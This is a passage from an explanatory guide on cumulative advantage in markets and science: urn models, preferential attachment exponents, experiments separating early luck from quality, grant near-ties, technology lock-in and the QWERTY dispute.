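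Small changes to the rule can reverse the long-run result. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the opposite colour. Pemantle notes that even if the drawn colour gains 1,000 balls and the other gains 1, the share always ends at one half. But with those numbers, the total has to grow by a factor of more than 10^150 before the expected distance from one half falls by half. The shares become nearly equal within a useful time only if the opposite colour gains a large number of balls relative to the drawn colour.

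### Chances that rise faster or slower than size

In Pólya's urn, a side with twice as many balls is twice as likely to gain the next one. A more general version makes each side's chance proportional to n^γ, where n is the number of balls it holds and γ is the attachment exponent. When the leader has 2 balls and the other side has 1, the leader gains the next ball 59 percent of the time if γ is 1/2, 67 percent if γ is 1 and 80 percent if γ is 2.

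Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, analysed a broad class of urns in which the chance of adding a ball of each colour depends on that colour's current share. A colour's share tends to rise when its chance of gaining the next ball is higher than its share, and to fall when that chance is lower. The share ends up at a fixed point, where it equals the chance. If γ is below 1, the only stable fixed point is one half, so the shares equalise. If γ is 1, every share is a fixed point. If γ is above 1, one half is unstable and the share moves towards 0 or 100 percent.

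When γ is above 1, one side wins all but finitely many of the draws. Oliveira (2009) sketches a short proof in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. In the proof, each side receives balls independently, and a side with n balls waits a random time, 1/n^γ on average, for the next one. The order in which balls arrive has the same probability distribution as in the urn. Because γ is above 1, the average waits add up to a finite total, so each side alone would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time. Once one side does so, the urn's infinite sequence of draws is complete, and the other side is left with finitely many balls. This is a random version of the growth law's singularity, with γ in place of p.

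The same clocks also give the leader's chance of eventually receiving every new ball. If γ is 2, that chance is about 88 percent when the leader starts with 2 balls against 1, and more than 99 percent when it starts with 20 against 10.

If γ is between 1/2 and 1, one side eventually takes the lead for good and the absolute gap keeps growing, even as the ratio between the two sides approaches 1.

Long-run results can mislead anyone concerned with a shorter period. The table shows a leader that starts at twice the follower's size, in a market so large that luck averages out.

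| γ | Leader's share now | After the total grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% | 61% | 57% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.25 | 67% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

With γ at 1.25, the leader eventually takes the whole market, but the follower first grows to about 1,560 times its starting size.

A clear leader can also take a long time to emerge from an even start. Oliveira shows that the chance of the two sides still being close after n balls shrinks like n^(1 − γ). If γ is 2, that chance halves each time the market doubles, but if γ is 1.1, the market must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. When γ is above 1 and the market is large enough, a lead usually lasts, and a side with 52 percent hardly ever falls back to 51 percent.

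Some rules of choice give one side a lasting lead but not a monopoly. In an example from Franchini's *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), each new customer asks three earlier customers, chosen at random, and follows the majority with probability q. If q is below 5/6, the shares return to one half. If q is 0.9, they settle at about 85 and 15 percent, and early luck or the starting position determines which side gets the larger share.

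### Growing networks

An urn model with two colours cannot include new entrants. The statistician Udny Yule allowed for them in 1925 to explain why a few genera contain very many species. Herbert Simon generalised the idea in 1955 and applied it to word frequencies, among other things, and Price later applied it to citations. Physicists call the mechanism preferential attachment, a name from Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999).

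In their model, one new node joins the network at each step and makes m links to existing nodes. It picks each of them with a probability proportional to the links that node already has. After t steps there are about mt links with 2mt ends, so a node with k links gains m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) new links per step. Solving dk/dt = k/(2t) for a node that joined at time t₀ with m links gives

k(t) = m·√(t/t₀)

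In this model, a node that joined at time 25 always has twice as many links, on average, as one that joined at time 100. The absolute gap between them widens, and the time the younger node lags behind grows in proportion to the age of the network. At time 400 the younger node has as many links as the older one had 300 steps earlier, and by time 800 the lag is 600 steps. The older node's share of all links still keeps falling because new nodes keep joining, so it never dominates the network.

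The number of nodes with k links is proportional to 1/k³. This is a power law, in which a few nodes have a great many links and most have very few. When Barabási and Albert removed preferential attachment, highly connected nodes practically disappeared. They also tried keeping preferential attachment but adding no new nodes, and the power law was only temporary because every node eventually became connected to every other.

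Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000), solved the model for other values of γ. When γ is below 1, very large hubs are much rarer than under a power law. Above 1, a single node ends up connected to nearly all the others. Above 2, the first node has some chance of receiving every link ever made, about 27 percent by their formula when γ is 3.

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, tested the theory's prediction for early entrants. He used a version of Price's model in which a paper's chance of being cited is proportional to its existing citations plus a constant, which allows new papers to get their first citation. The main test used 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, a field that hardly existed in physics before the late 1990s. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, and the second tenth,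 published only a little later, averaged 26. Newman set the model's two parameters using only the overall distribution of citations, and with those values the model predicts an average of about 22 for the second tenth.

In Simon's model, each new item starts a new group with a small probability ρ and otherwise joins an existing one, with larger groups more likely to gain it. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) shows that the first group grows to about 1/ρ times the size expected from the pattern among the others. It also compares Barabási and Albert's paper, which founded the field, with 692 later ones that had "scale-free networks" in their titles. The founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the later papers implied, and the model predicted about 9.5 times.

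Newman found a strong first-mover effect in 24 years of research on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, but none in research on adult neural stem cells. The stem cell papers belonged to a larger, established field, so even the earliest of them had plenty of competition for citations. An analyst should check whether a supposed first mover opened a new market or only a niche within an existing one.

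*First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compared pairs of similar papers, which removes some differences in content, and found that the earlier paper tended to have more citations. But the pairs could be any number of years apart, so some of the difference may come from the earlier paper having more time to collect citations.

### Two ways for latecomers to win

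Older nodes don't always stay ahead, since newer search engines have displaced earlier ones. Newman mentions that Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman looked for a first-mover effect among websites and found no evidence of one.

*Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* (Bianconi and Barabási, 2001) gives each node a fitness, which stands for lasting qualities such as the content of a website. A node's chance of gaining a link is proportional to its fitness times the number of links it already has. Its links then grow as (t/t₀)^β, where t₀ is the time it joined and β is proportional to its fitness instead of being 1/2 for every node. A fitter node therefore eventually overtakes any less fit node, however late it joined.

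A fitter newcomer can take a long time to overtake an older node. Suppose one node joins at time 10 and another, with 50 percent higher fitness, joins at time 100. The newcomer overtakes at time 10,000, when the network is a hundred times larger than when the newcomer joined. With only 10 percent higher fitness, it overtakes at time 10^12. If the network doubles every year, overtaking takes between six and seven years with the 50 percent advantage and 33 years with the 10 percent advantage. A slightly better product may therefore trail an older rival for as long as the market matters.

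The outcome also depends on how much fitness varies between nodes. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási distinguish three regimes. With equal fitness, the earliest nodes gain the most links. With moderate differences, fitter nodes gain more links but none dominates. With some distributions of fitness, the fittest node takes a lasting share of all links even though γ is 1. A winner-takes-all market therefore doesn't prove that γ is above 1.

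Ageing can also help newcomers compete, because readers lose interest in old papers and old products go out of date. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) reports that, among scientific papers with the same number of citations, the ability to attract more falls roughly with the square of a paper's age after the first year or two. For patents, the exponent is between 1.3 and 1.6 instead of 2. If papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have (γ = 1), a paper twice as old as its rival needs about four times as many citations to attract new ones at the same rate. Ageing helps newcomers only if the leader can't renew its product. A company that releases a new version every few months resets the product's age and keeps its users.

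### Measured exponents

The direct way to measure γ is to record how many links each node has at one date, count the new links each gains over the following period, and see how the gains rise with the starting number. Few nodes have very many links, so the counts for those nodes are noisy. *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks* reduces the noise by adding up the gains, starting with the nodes that have the fewest links. On logarithmic scales, the running total has a slope of γ + 1.

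This method gave values of γ close to 1 for citations to 1988 papers in *Physical Review Letters*, and 1.05 for the Internet between 1999 and 2000. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* summarises later measurements with larger samples, which found γ to be about 1.25 for citations to both papers and patents. It also gives values of 0.8 to 0.9 for collaborations among scientists and film actors. In some networks, the best-connected nodes attracted fewer new links than less connected ones did.

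Researchers disagree most about collaboration. In *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks*, Newman found that the rate at which scientists gained new co-authors rose in proportion to the number they already had (an exponent of 1), up to a point, and then flattened. *Correlations in Bipartite Collaboration Networks* reports exponents of about 0.6 to 0.75 in networks from the same preprint archive, and 0.65 for film actors. The difference matters because a lead lasts forever at an exponent of 1 but eventually disappears at 0.75.

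*Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) measured exponents in 47 networks. Most were below 1, about 30 percent were above 1, and the value depended on the type of network. An analyst who borrows an exponent should therefore take it from a similar kind of market, not from just any online network.

Two biases affect these estimates. If some nodes are better, they hold more links and also gain more, so an analyst who ignores quality will overstate γ. The software package *PAFit* (2017) is designed to avoid this by estimating the effect of size and each node's fitness together from dated records. Coarse dates have the opposite effect, because losing the order of links within a day makes attachment look weaker than it is. *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks* (2026) estimated an exponent of just 0.15 to 0.2 for one network, but its records showed only the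 day of each link. Large exponents were also hard to distinguish from one another with these data.

### The dispute over power laws

Many researchers have skipped this test and inferred preferential attachment from a snapshot of a network. Barabási and Albert found power laws among film actors, web pages, citations and the power grid of the western United States, and suggested that such laws were a general property of growing networks. Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) and found little support for that suggestion. About 43 percent showed no evidence of a power law, direct or indirect.

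Critics replied that the tests were too strict. Voitalov and colleagues allowed departures from a pure power law among nodes with few links, and concluded that scale-free networks (those that follow a power law) are definitely not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argued that any real network is too small to show a perfect power law. It compared smaller samples drawn from each network and found that, in many of them, the distribution of links changed with size as theory predicts. More recently, *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (November 2026) found a bias in fits that let software choose where the power law begins.

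Someone judging a lead can mostly ignore this dispute, because even a perfect power law would not show whether the lead will last. Krapivsky and colleagues calculated that networks with γ anywhere from 0.8 to 1 have almost the same distribution for nodes with up to 1,000 links. The most-cited paper in a set of 783,339 had 8,904 citations, which they could match with a γ of either about 0.86 or 1. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often treat a power law as evidence of preferential attachment. Other mechanisms can also produce one, so finding a power law in a single snapshot doesn't even establish that success attracts success.

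### What to measure and how far to widen the forecast

To estimate γ for two competitors, an analyst needs their sizes at one date and their gains over the following period. The estimate is γ = ln(ratio of gains)/ln(ratio of sizes). If a leader with two thirds of existing users wins 80 percent of new ones, γ is 2. If it wins 60 percent, γ is about 0.58. The formula assumes that the two are equally good and equally fresh, so any advantage the leader has in quality or freshness is counted as an effect of its size.

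Small samples are nearly useless for estimating γ. If the leader wins 60 of 100 new users, the 95 percent range for γ runs from about 0 to 1.2, which includes both rapid equalisation and eventual monopoly. If it wins 6,000 of 10,000, the range narrows to 0.53 to 0.64, provided the users chose independently.

A steady share is also weak evidence. A leader might hold two thirds of a market because γ is 1, in which case a one-off subsidy to the follower would have a permanent effect. Or γ might be 1/2 and the leader's product about 41 percent more attractive, in which case the shares would drift back after the subsidy. Franchini notes that a steady share identifies only a single fixed point. The analyst has to watch how the share moves after a disturbance, such as a supply failure or a temporary price cut.

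The allowance for early luck depends on how many independent choices produced the lead. A company that buys 10,000 subscriptions makes one choice, and so does a group of friends who all follow the same person. If 20 of 30 large buyers have chosen the leader and γ is about 1, then in the urn model the leader's final share has a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points. If the forecast covers only the next 30 buyers, the standard deviation is 6 points, because only half of the variance has appeared by then.

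With 2 million independent users against 1 million, the same formula gives 0.03 points, so luck in future choices hardly matters. The forecast should still be wide, because γ is uncertain. If γ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.25, the leader's share could be 61 to 77 percent after the market grows tenfold, and 57 to 88 percent after it grows a hundredfold. When γ is well above 1 and the starting numbers are small, a single range is misleading, because the leader ends up with nearly everything or nearly nothing. The forecast should then give the probability of each outcome, such as 88 and 12 percent for a start of 2 against 1 with γ at 2.

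## Separate the effect of early success from underlying quality

A leader may keep winning new customers because it is ahead, or because its product is better. Both explanations can fit the same sales record, but they lead to opposite forecasts if the leader loses its position by accident. It will probably regain the lead without help if its product is better, but probably not if it was winning because it was ahead.

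### Two explanations for the same record

In *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) prove that the ambiguity seen in Pólya's urn affects a very wide class of models. Their simplest example compares an urn that starts with one ball for success and one for failure to a person with a fixed, hidden chance p of success on every attempt, where p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

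Every sequence of successes and failures has the same probability in the urn and the talent model. The chance of two successes in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 in the urn. In the talent model it is the average of p², which is also 1/3. The chance of a success followed by a failure is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 in the urn, and the average of p(1 − p) is also 1/6. After nine successes in ten attempts, the chance of another success is 83 percent in both models.

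The models differ only after an outside intervention. If an accident resets the urn to one ball of each kind, the chance of success falls to 50 percent, but a talented person who loses all their past winnings still has an 83 percent chance. Giving a beginner one free success raises the chance of the next from 50 to 67 percent in the urn model but doesn't change it in the talent model.

The general theorem shows that for any model in which each result depends on fixed talent and fresh luck, there is another model without talent, in which results depend on earlier results and luck. Both models give every possible record the same probability, so data on more competitors don't help tell them apart.

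When earlier results cause later ones, a model with fixed talent can reproduce the same probabilities only if the order of the results doesn't affect how likely they are. If the effect of talent can change over time, a talent model can always reproduce them, but its hidden variable may not be anything people would normally call talent.

An accelerating run of contracts is not evidence that a company benefits from cumulative advantage. Each contract may raise the rate at which the company wins more, but the same records could come from companies whose contracts have no effect on one another, if each company has its own fixed quality and demand grows exponentially for all of them.

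Gelastopoulos and colleagues accept that when two models make the same predictions, one may be simpler than the other. In one talent model of citations, forecasts for a scientist's next paper become more precise as papers accumulate, because the record reveals the scientist's ability. The equivalent model without talent has to assume the same gain in precision without explaining it.

Statistical controls may not separate the effect of early success from quality either. Thomas Biegert, Michael Kühhirt and Wim Van Lancker argued in 2023 that past honours bias the selection of basketball players for the NBA's All-Star game. Peter McMahan and Eran Shor disputed this in 2024, and the original team replied in *Sociological Science* in March 2026. Much of the dispute is about which variables belong in the model.

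### False signs of decay and compounding

Regression to the mean is the most common reason a lead appears to decay when it hasn't. Suppose each competitor's score is the sum of talent and luck, and both vary equally across competitors. A competitor that scores 2 points above average then has, on average, 1 point of extra talent and 1 point of good luck. It keeps the talent but not the luck, so its expected lead next time is only 1 point, even though its advantage in talent is unchanged.

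A third measurement helps distinguish regression to the mean from a lead that halves each period. Under regression to the mean, the expected scores are 2, 1 and 1, because the luck disappears only once. If the lead keeps halving, they are 2, 1 and 0.5. An analyst can also use one set of results to identify the leader and start measuring its lead from the next set. This second method matters most when a single test determines the leader, as when a company announces that its AI model has the top score on a benchmark.

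Survivorship bias can make leads seem to compound when they don't. Suppose 400 leaders in separate markets are each 10 points ahead of their nearest rival. Every year each lead widens or narrows by 5 points with equal probability, so there is no cumulative advantage. After two years, about 100 leads have grown to 20 points, 200 are back at 10 and 100 have disappeared. The average across all 400 is still 10 points, but in a database that includes only current leaders it is 13.3, so leads seem to have grown by a third. To avoid this bias, the analyst has to list the leaders at the start and follow all of them, including those that closed or merged.

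### Experiments with songs, donations and petitions

An experiment can break the link between quality and early success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. The site assigned each participant to one of nine separate "worlds". Participants in eight of them could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, while those in the ninth could not.

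All eight worlds had the same songs, so large differences between them had to come from early chance and the reactions to it. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did poorly.

The ninth world also shows that a good fit can mislead. Nobody there saw earlier downloads, so they couldn't influence later ones. Yet when Gelastopoulos and colleagues fitted a Pólya urn to its downloads, the model reproduced the spread of popularity very well. An analyst who didn't know the design could have taken this as strong evidence that success bred success.

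In a later experiment with 12,207 people, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity rankings and showed the false figures to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the best songs eventually recovered, so the market did not settle into the inverted order.

Music Lab measured only how listeners respond to popularity. A company can use early revenue to improve its product, but the songs in the experiment couldn't improve as they became popular. Listeners could also switch freely from one song to another. The experiment therefore leaves out some of the strongest reasons for a commercial lead to last.

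Field experiments on real websites have the same limit but involve more natural choices. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes four by Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil. The researchers gave early success to people or projects chosen at random, then counted later success, excluding the gift itself.

| Site | Sample | Random gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with it |
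|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive editors | An award | Fewer awards | More awards |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

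Larger gifts had diminishing effects. In a further experiment on Kickstarter, 32 percent of projects attracted funding without a gift, 74 percent after a gift from one donor, and 87 percent after gifts from four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. Some flattening was inevitable because a percentage can't exceed 100, but the odds of attracting funding also rose less with later gifts, increasing about sixfold with the first donor and by a further factor of about 2.4 with the other three.

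These figures allow a rough estimate of the attachment exponent γ. If later donations arrived independently, 74 and 87 percent would correspond to averages of about 1.35 and 2.04 donations. Four times the early support then brought about 1.5 times as many later donations, so γ was about 0.3. At that exponent, an early lead can matter a good deal but does not compound.

The petition result could have been chance, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 of their own petitions about economic inequality (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016). They started each petition with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. On average, the petitions then attracted 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 more signatures, respectively, not counting people who signed more than one of the petitions. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to attract one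 more. Comparing the smallest and largest starting counts gives a γ of about 0.2.

The design probably understates how much early signatures help popular petitions. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's popular list, so the experiment measured the effect of showing people a higher signature count but not of reaching a larger audience. Someone estimating γ for a market should check whether popularity also brings better placement, as it does in many app stores and search results.

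An early setback may not last as long as an early success. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave comments on a website a positive or negative first vote, in a sample of more than 100,000 comments. The positive first votes attracted more positive votes. The negative ones attracted more negative votes, but other users gave enough positive votes to offset them. In some settings, early support can even reduce later support. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* reports, from fundraising website data and two experiments with students, that telling people about earlier donations reduced giving to campaigns near their goal.

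### Near-ties for research grants

Grants involve higher stakes and longer periods than downloads or petitions. Funders don't award them at random, but applicants just above and below a funding line have such similar scores that chance largely decides who wins. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares recent PhDs who narrowly won an early-career grant with those who narrowly missed one, in a Dutch programme where every winner had a higher score than every loser.

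Of the narrow winners, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. The gap in later funding, excluding the original €250,000 grant, was about €40,000 after four years and €180,000 after eight. This gap accounted for 40 percent of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants. After 10 to 16 years, 28 percent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

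Part of the gap arose because only 40 percent of the losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the winners. About 25 percent of the losers' applications and 44 percent of the winners' succeeded, although the people who chose to apply again may not be comparable. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had led to more publications or citations. Reviewers may have been impressed by the grant itself, or winners may have had more time to write good applications.

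A larger replication found a much smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, studied 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26 percent of early winners won later grants, compared with 15 percent of early losers. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, so most of the apparent advantage reflected differences between the applicants. There was also about a 9 percent probability that the true effect close to the line was zero or negative.

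Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, so the comparison was less clean than the Dutch one. The data also left out applications to other funders. But the replication supports Bol and colleagues' finding that reapplying matters. In a model that adjusts for estimated quality, 36 percent of average early winners had applied again after five years, compared with 29 percent of losers. Winning did not clearly improve later review scores.

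The replication also casts doubt on an earlier finding that a setback makes researchers stronger. Among researchers who applied again, narrow losers had better-cited papers than narrow winners, but this is probably another case of survivorship bias. If losers with weaker records are more likely to give up, those who return will look stronger even if they learned nothing from losing. One referee pointed out that the pattern seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

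Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council, of whom 408 won awards. Winners later had more research income, but overall did not publish more or receive more citations. Among women, winners were cited more than losers. The study compared all winners and losers in the final round and gave more weight to those who resembled the other group in age, publications and other recorded traits. Unlike a comparison of near-ties, this method can't remove differences that the council's reviewers saw but the data do not record.

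### Prizes and papers already written

Another way to hold quality constant is to study work that is already finished. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) looked at scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, had appointed as investigators. The appointment brings prestige and funding, but it can't improve a paper the scientist has already published. The researchers compared citations to these earlier papers with citations to a carefully matched set of other papers.

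The appointment brought a small increase in citations that soon faded. The increase was larger when readers had more reason to be unsure of a paper's quality. Azoulay told MIT News that recent papers, papers in new fields and papers in less prominent journals gained the most. Customers may also rely most on a company's reputation when they can't easily test its product, so better public tests could weaken the advantage a leader gets from its reputation.

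Matching can't rule out every other explanation. The institute may be good at spotting scientists whose work is about to become popular, in which case some of the extra citations would have come anyway and the true effect of prestige would be smaller still. The design also doesn't measure how the new money affected later work.

### When only a few firms or states compete

An analyst can't randomly assign market share to chip makers, let alone countries. The best substitute is a shock that changes a competitor's position without changing its quality. A temporary shipping failure may qualify. An export ban that deprives a company of advanced chips does not, because it probably also makes the company's products worse.

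A shock can separate the two explanations given earlier for a steady two-thirds share, a γ of 1 with equal products and a γ of 1/2 with the leader's product 41 percent more attractive. Suppose the shock cuts the leader's share to 50 percent. The leader should then win 50 percent of new customers if the products are equal and 59 percent if its product is better. If 59 of the next 100 independent customers choose the old leader, the evidence favours the better-product explanation by about five to one. The leader's share of all customers reveals the difference much more slowly. Even if its product is better, that share will be only halfway back to two thirds when the market has quadrupled.

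Near-ties help separate the effect of winning from underlying quality if there are enough of them. When suppliers compete for dozens of public contracts, some will lose by only a point or two. The analyst can confirm that narrow winners and narrow losers had similar records beforehand, then check whether the winners do better in later tenders. The results apply best to evenly matched competitors, since a leader twice its rival's size may benefit either more or less than they do from another win.

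Reversals of position are harder to interpret. If the new leader starts to grow as fast as the old one did, and the old leader slows down, the advantage seems to come from the position. If the old leader still grows faster from second place, it is probably the better competitor. But followers often overtake because they have improved, and their growth afterward can look like a benefit of being in front. Reversals with an outside cause, such as a court ruling against the leader, are better evidence.

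When advantage accumulates, a weaker competitor can stay in front for a very long time after a lucky start, so waiting for the better one to win is not a reliable test of quality. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2014) models contests that depend on both skill and luck. Without cumulative advantage, the more skilled side soon wins, and the chance that a contest is still going falls exponentially with time. With cumulative advantage, that chance falls only as a power of time, however large the difference in skill.

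If there has been no useful shock, near-tie or reversal, the analyst should make a separate forecast for each explanation and weight it by how likely that explanation is. For the competitor with nine successes in ten attempts, both forecasts are 83 percent while its position is intact, so the weights make no difference. If it loses its accumulated advantage, the early-success forecast drops to 50 percent and the quality forecast stays at 83 percent. An analyst who finds the two explanations equally likely should then expect 67 percent.

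## Look for lock-in and learning by doing

A better product may fail to win back a lost lead if buyers care how many other people use it. An office worker who prefers the follower's software may still choose the leader's to exchange files with colleagues. Economists call it lock-in when so many people use the leader's product that even those who prefer the follower's choose it. Early production can also lower a leader's costs through practice, which is called learning by doing. That cost advantage usually fades unless the leader keeps selling more than the follower.

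### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Alfred Marshall saw in the nineteenth century that if several firms' costs each fall as they grow, one firm will take the market. He could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur made the problem solvable by adding chance. The working paper took six years and 14 rewrites to reach a journal in 1989, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that first issued it.

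In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half of them (type R) prefer A and half (type S) prefer B. Each person's payoff also depends on how many people have already chosen each technology (n_A and n_B). In the example below, choosing the preferred technology adds 2 to a person's payoff, and each earlier adopter of the chosen technology adds 0.5.

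| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5·n_A | 8 + 0.5·n_B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.5·n_A | 10 + 0.5·n_B |

Only the difference d = n_A − n_B matters. A type S adopter chooses A over B when 0.5·d is more than 2, which means A is at least 5 adopters ahead. At exactly 4 the payoffs are equal, and we assume the adopter follows their natural preference. Once A is 5 ahead, both types choose it, so its lead grows with every arrival. The same happens in reverse if B gets 5 ahead.

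Until then everyone follows their own preference, so d rises or falls by 1 with equal probability. This is a random walk with absorbing barriers at 5 and −5, meaning that the walk ends when it reaches either one. A's chance of winning from any position between the barriers is the average of its chances one step up and one step down. It therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at d = −5 to 1 at d = 5, and equals (d + 5)/10. With a head start of 2, A has a 7 in 10 chance of winning. Lock-in then takes 21 more adopters on average, compared with 25 from an even start.

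In Pólya's urn, a lead of 102 to 100 is much less valuable than one of 2 to 0, but in Arthur's model both win 7 times in 10, because the chance of winning depends on the size of the absolute gap relative to the barrier. In a table that the economic historian Douglas Puffert adapts from Arthur's 1989 article, the natural preference is again worth 2, but each earlier adopter adds only 0.1. This puts the barrier at 21, and a head start of 2 wins just 55 percent of the time.

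Adopters' preferences can outweigh a small head start. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for when one type of adopter outnumbers the other. In the first example, if 60 percent of adopters prefer the follower's technology, a leader that is 2 ahead wins only 28 percent of the time, but a leader that is 4 ahead still wins 66 percent of the time.

Lock-in needs increasing returns, meaning that each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. Under constant returns, earlier adopters don't affect later choices, so there are no barriers. The typical gap grows with the square root of the number of adopters, so after 10,000 adopters it is around 100 and the shares are close to equal. Under diminishing returns, each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive once the best dam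 sites are in use. If each earlier adopter subtracts 0.5 in the example, people who prefer A switch to B when A gets 5 ahead. The barriers now push the walk back towards the middle.

Increasing returns don't always lead to lock-in. If the benefit of other users stops growing after the third, it never exceeds 1.5. That is too little to outweigh a natural preference of 2, so both technologies survive. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, report a result by Andrea Bassanini and Giovanni Dosi that a market can also stay divided if its users differ enough, even when returns increase without limit. Arthur mentions two types of cotton-spinning machine that shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton.

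A market share of 90 percent therefore doesn't establish lock-in. If new customers whose needs clearly suit the follower's product still choose it, the market has not reached the barrier.

The model also shows why timing matters for a government that wants to help the follower. When A is 20 ahead, a subsidy for B must exceed 8 to bring back people who naturally prefer B, and 12 to attract everyone else. A subsidy of 8 or less changes nothing, while one above 12 drives A out of the market if it continues long enough. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset.

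### Network effects and expectations

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. The effect is direct for telephones, where each new subscriber is another person to call. It is indirect for a games console, where more owners attract more games.

Arthur's adopters look only at past choices, but someone who buys a telephone also cares who will have one next year. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985) modeled these expectations in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. If everyone expects a network to become large, they join it and it does, so either of two rival networks can win. In the worked example, suppose 100 people choose at the same moment and each expects the other 99 to choose A. Even a type S adopter then expects 57.5 from A and only 10 from B. If each expects the others to choose B, a type R adopter expects 57.5 from B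 and only 10 from A.

A head start can therefore matter even when the leader has few users, because it gives people a reason to expect the leader to win. The advantage can also disappear as quickly as those expectations change. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others', while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

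Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) shows that users will all switch to a new standard if they all prefer it and know that the others do too. If each is unsure what the others want, they may all wait for someone else to move first, and the old standard survives although everyone would prefer the new one. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Their 1986 article on installed bases shows that new users can also rush to a new technology and strand those who keep the old one. Announcing a new product before it is ready can help it replace the old one by persuading buyers to wait.

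The users who matter to a customer are the ones they deal with, who may be a small part of the market. Puffert describes how new railways nearly always adopted the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connected to, so different regions settled on different gauges. Australia and Argentina still have three each. A company with most of the world's users may still be the follower in a particular country or profession.

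### The keyboard dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes had developed a layout close to QWERTY by 1873 while trying to stop his machine's type bars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and other makers soon offered different layouts.

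Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers first adapted it to QWERTY. Employers bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Building a machine with a different keyboard became cheap, but retraining a typist remained expensive, so rival makers switched to QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1930s keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

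Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis first disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which found almost nothing to support the view that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, described the Navy study, in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak became 75 percent faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the study used single first and last tests for the Dvorak group and averages of four tests for the QWERTY group, which made the QWERTY gain look smaller. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

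In the 1950s, Earle Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US General Services Administration, and the results favoured QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

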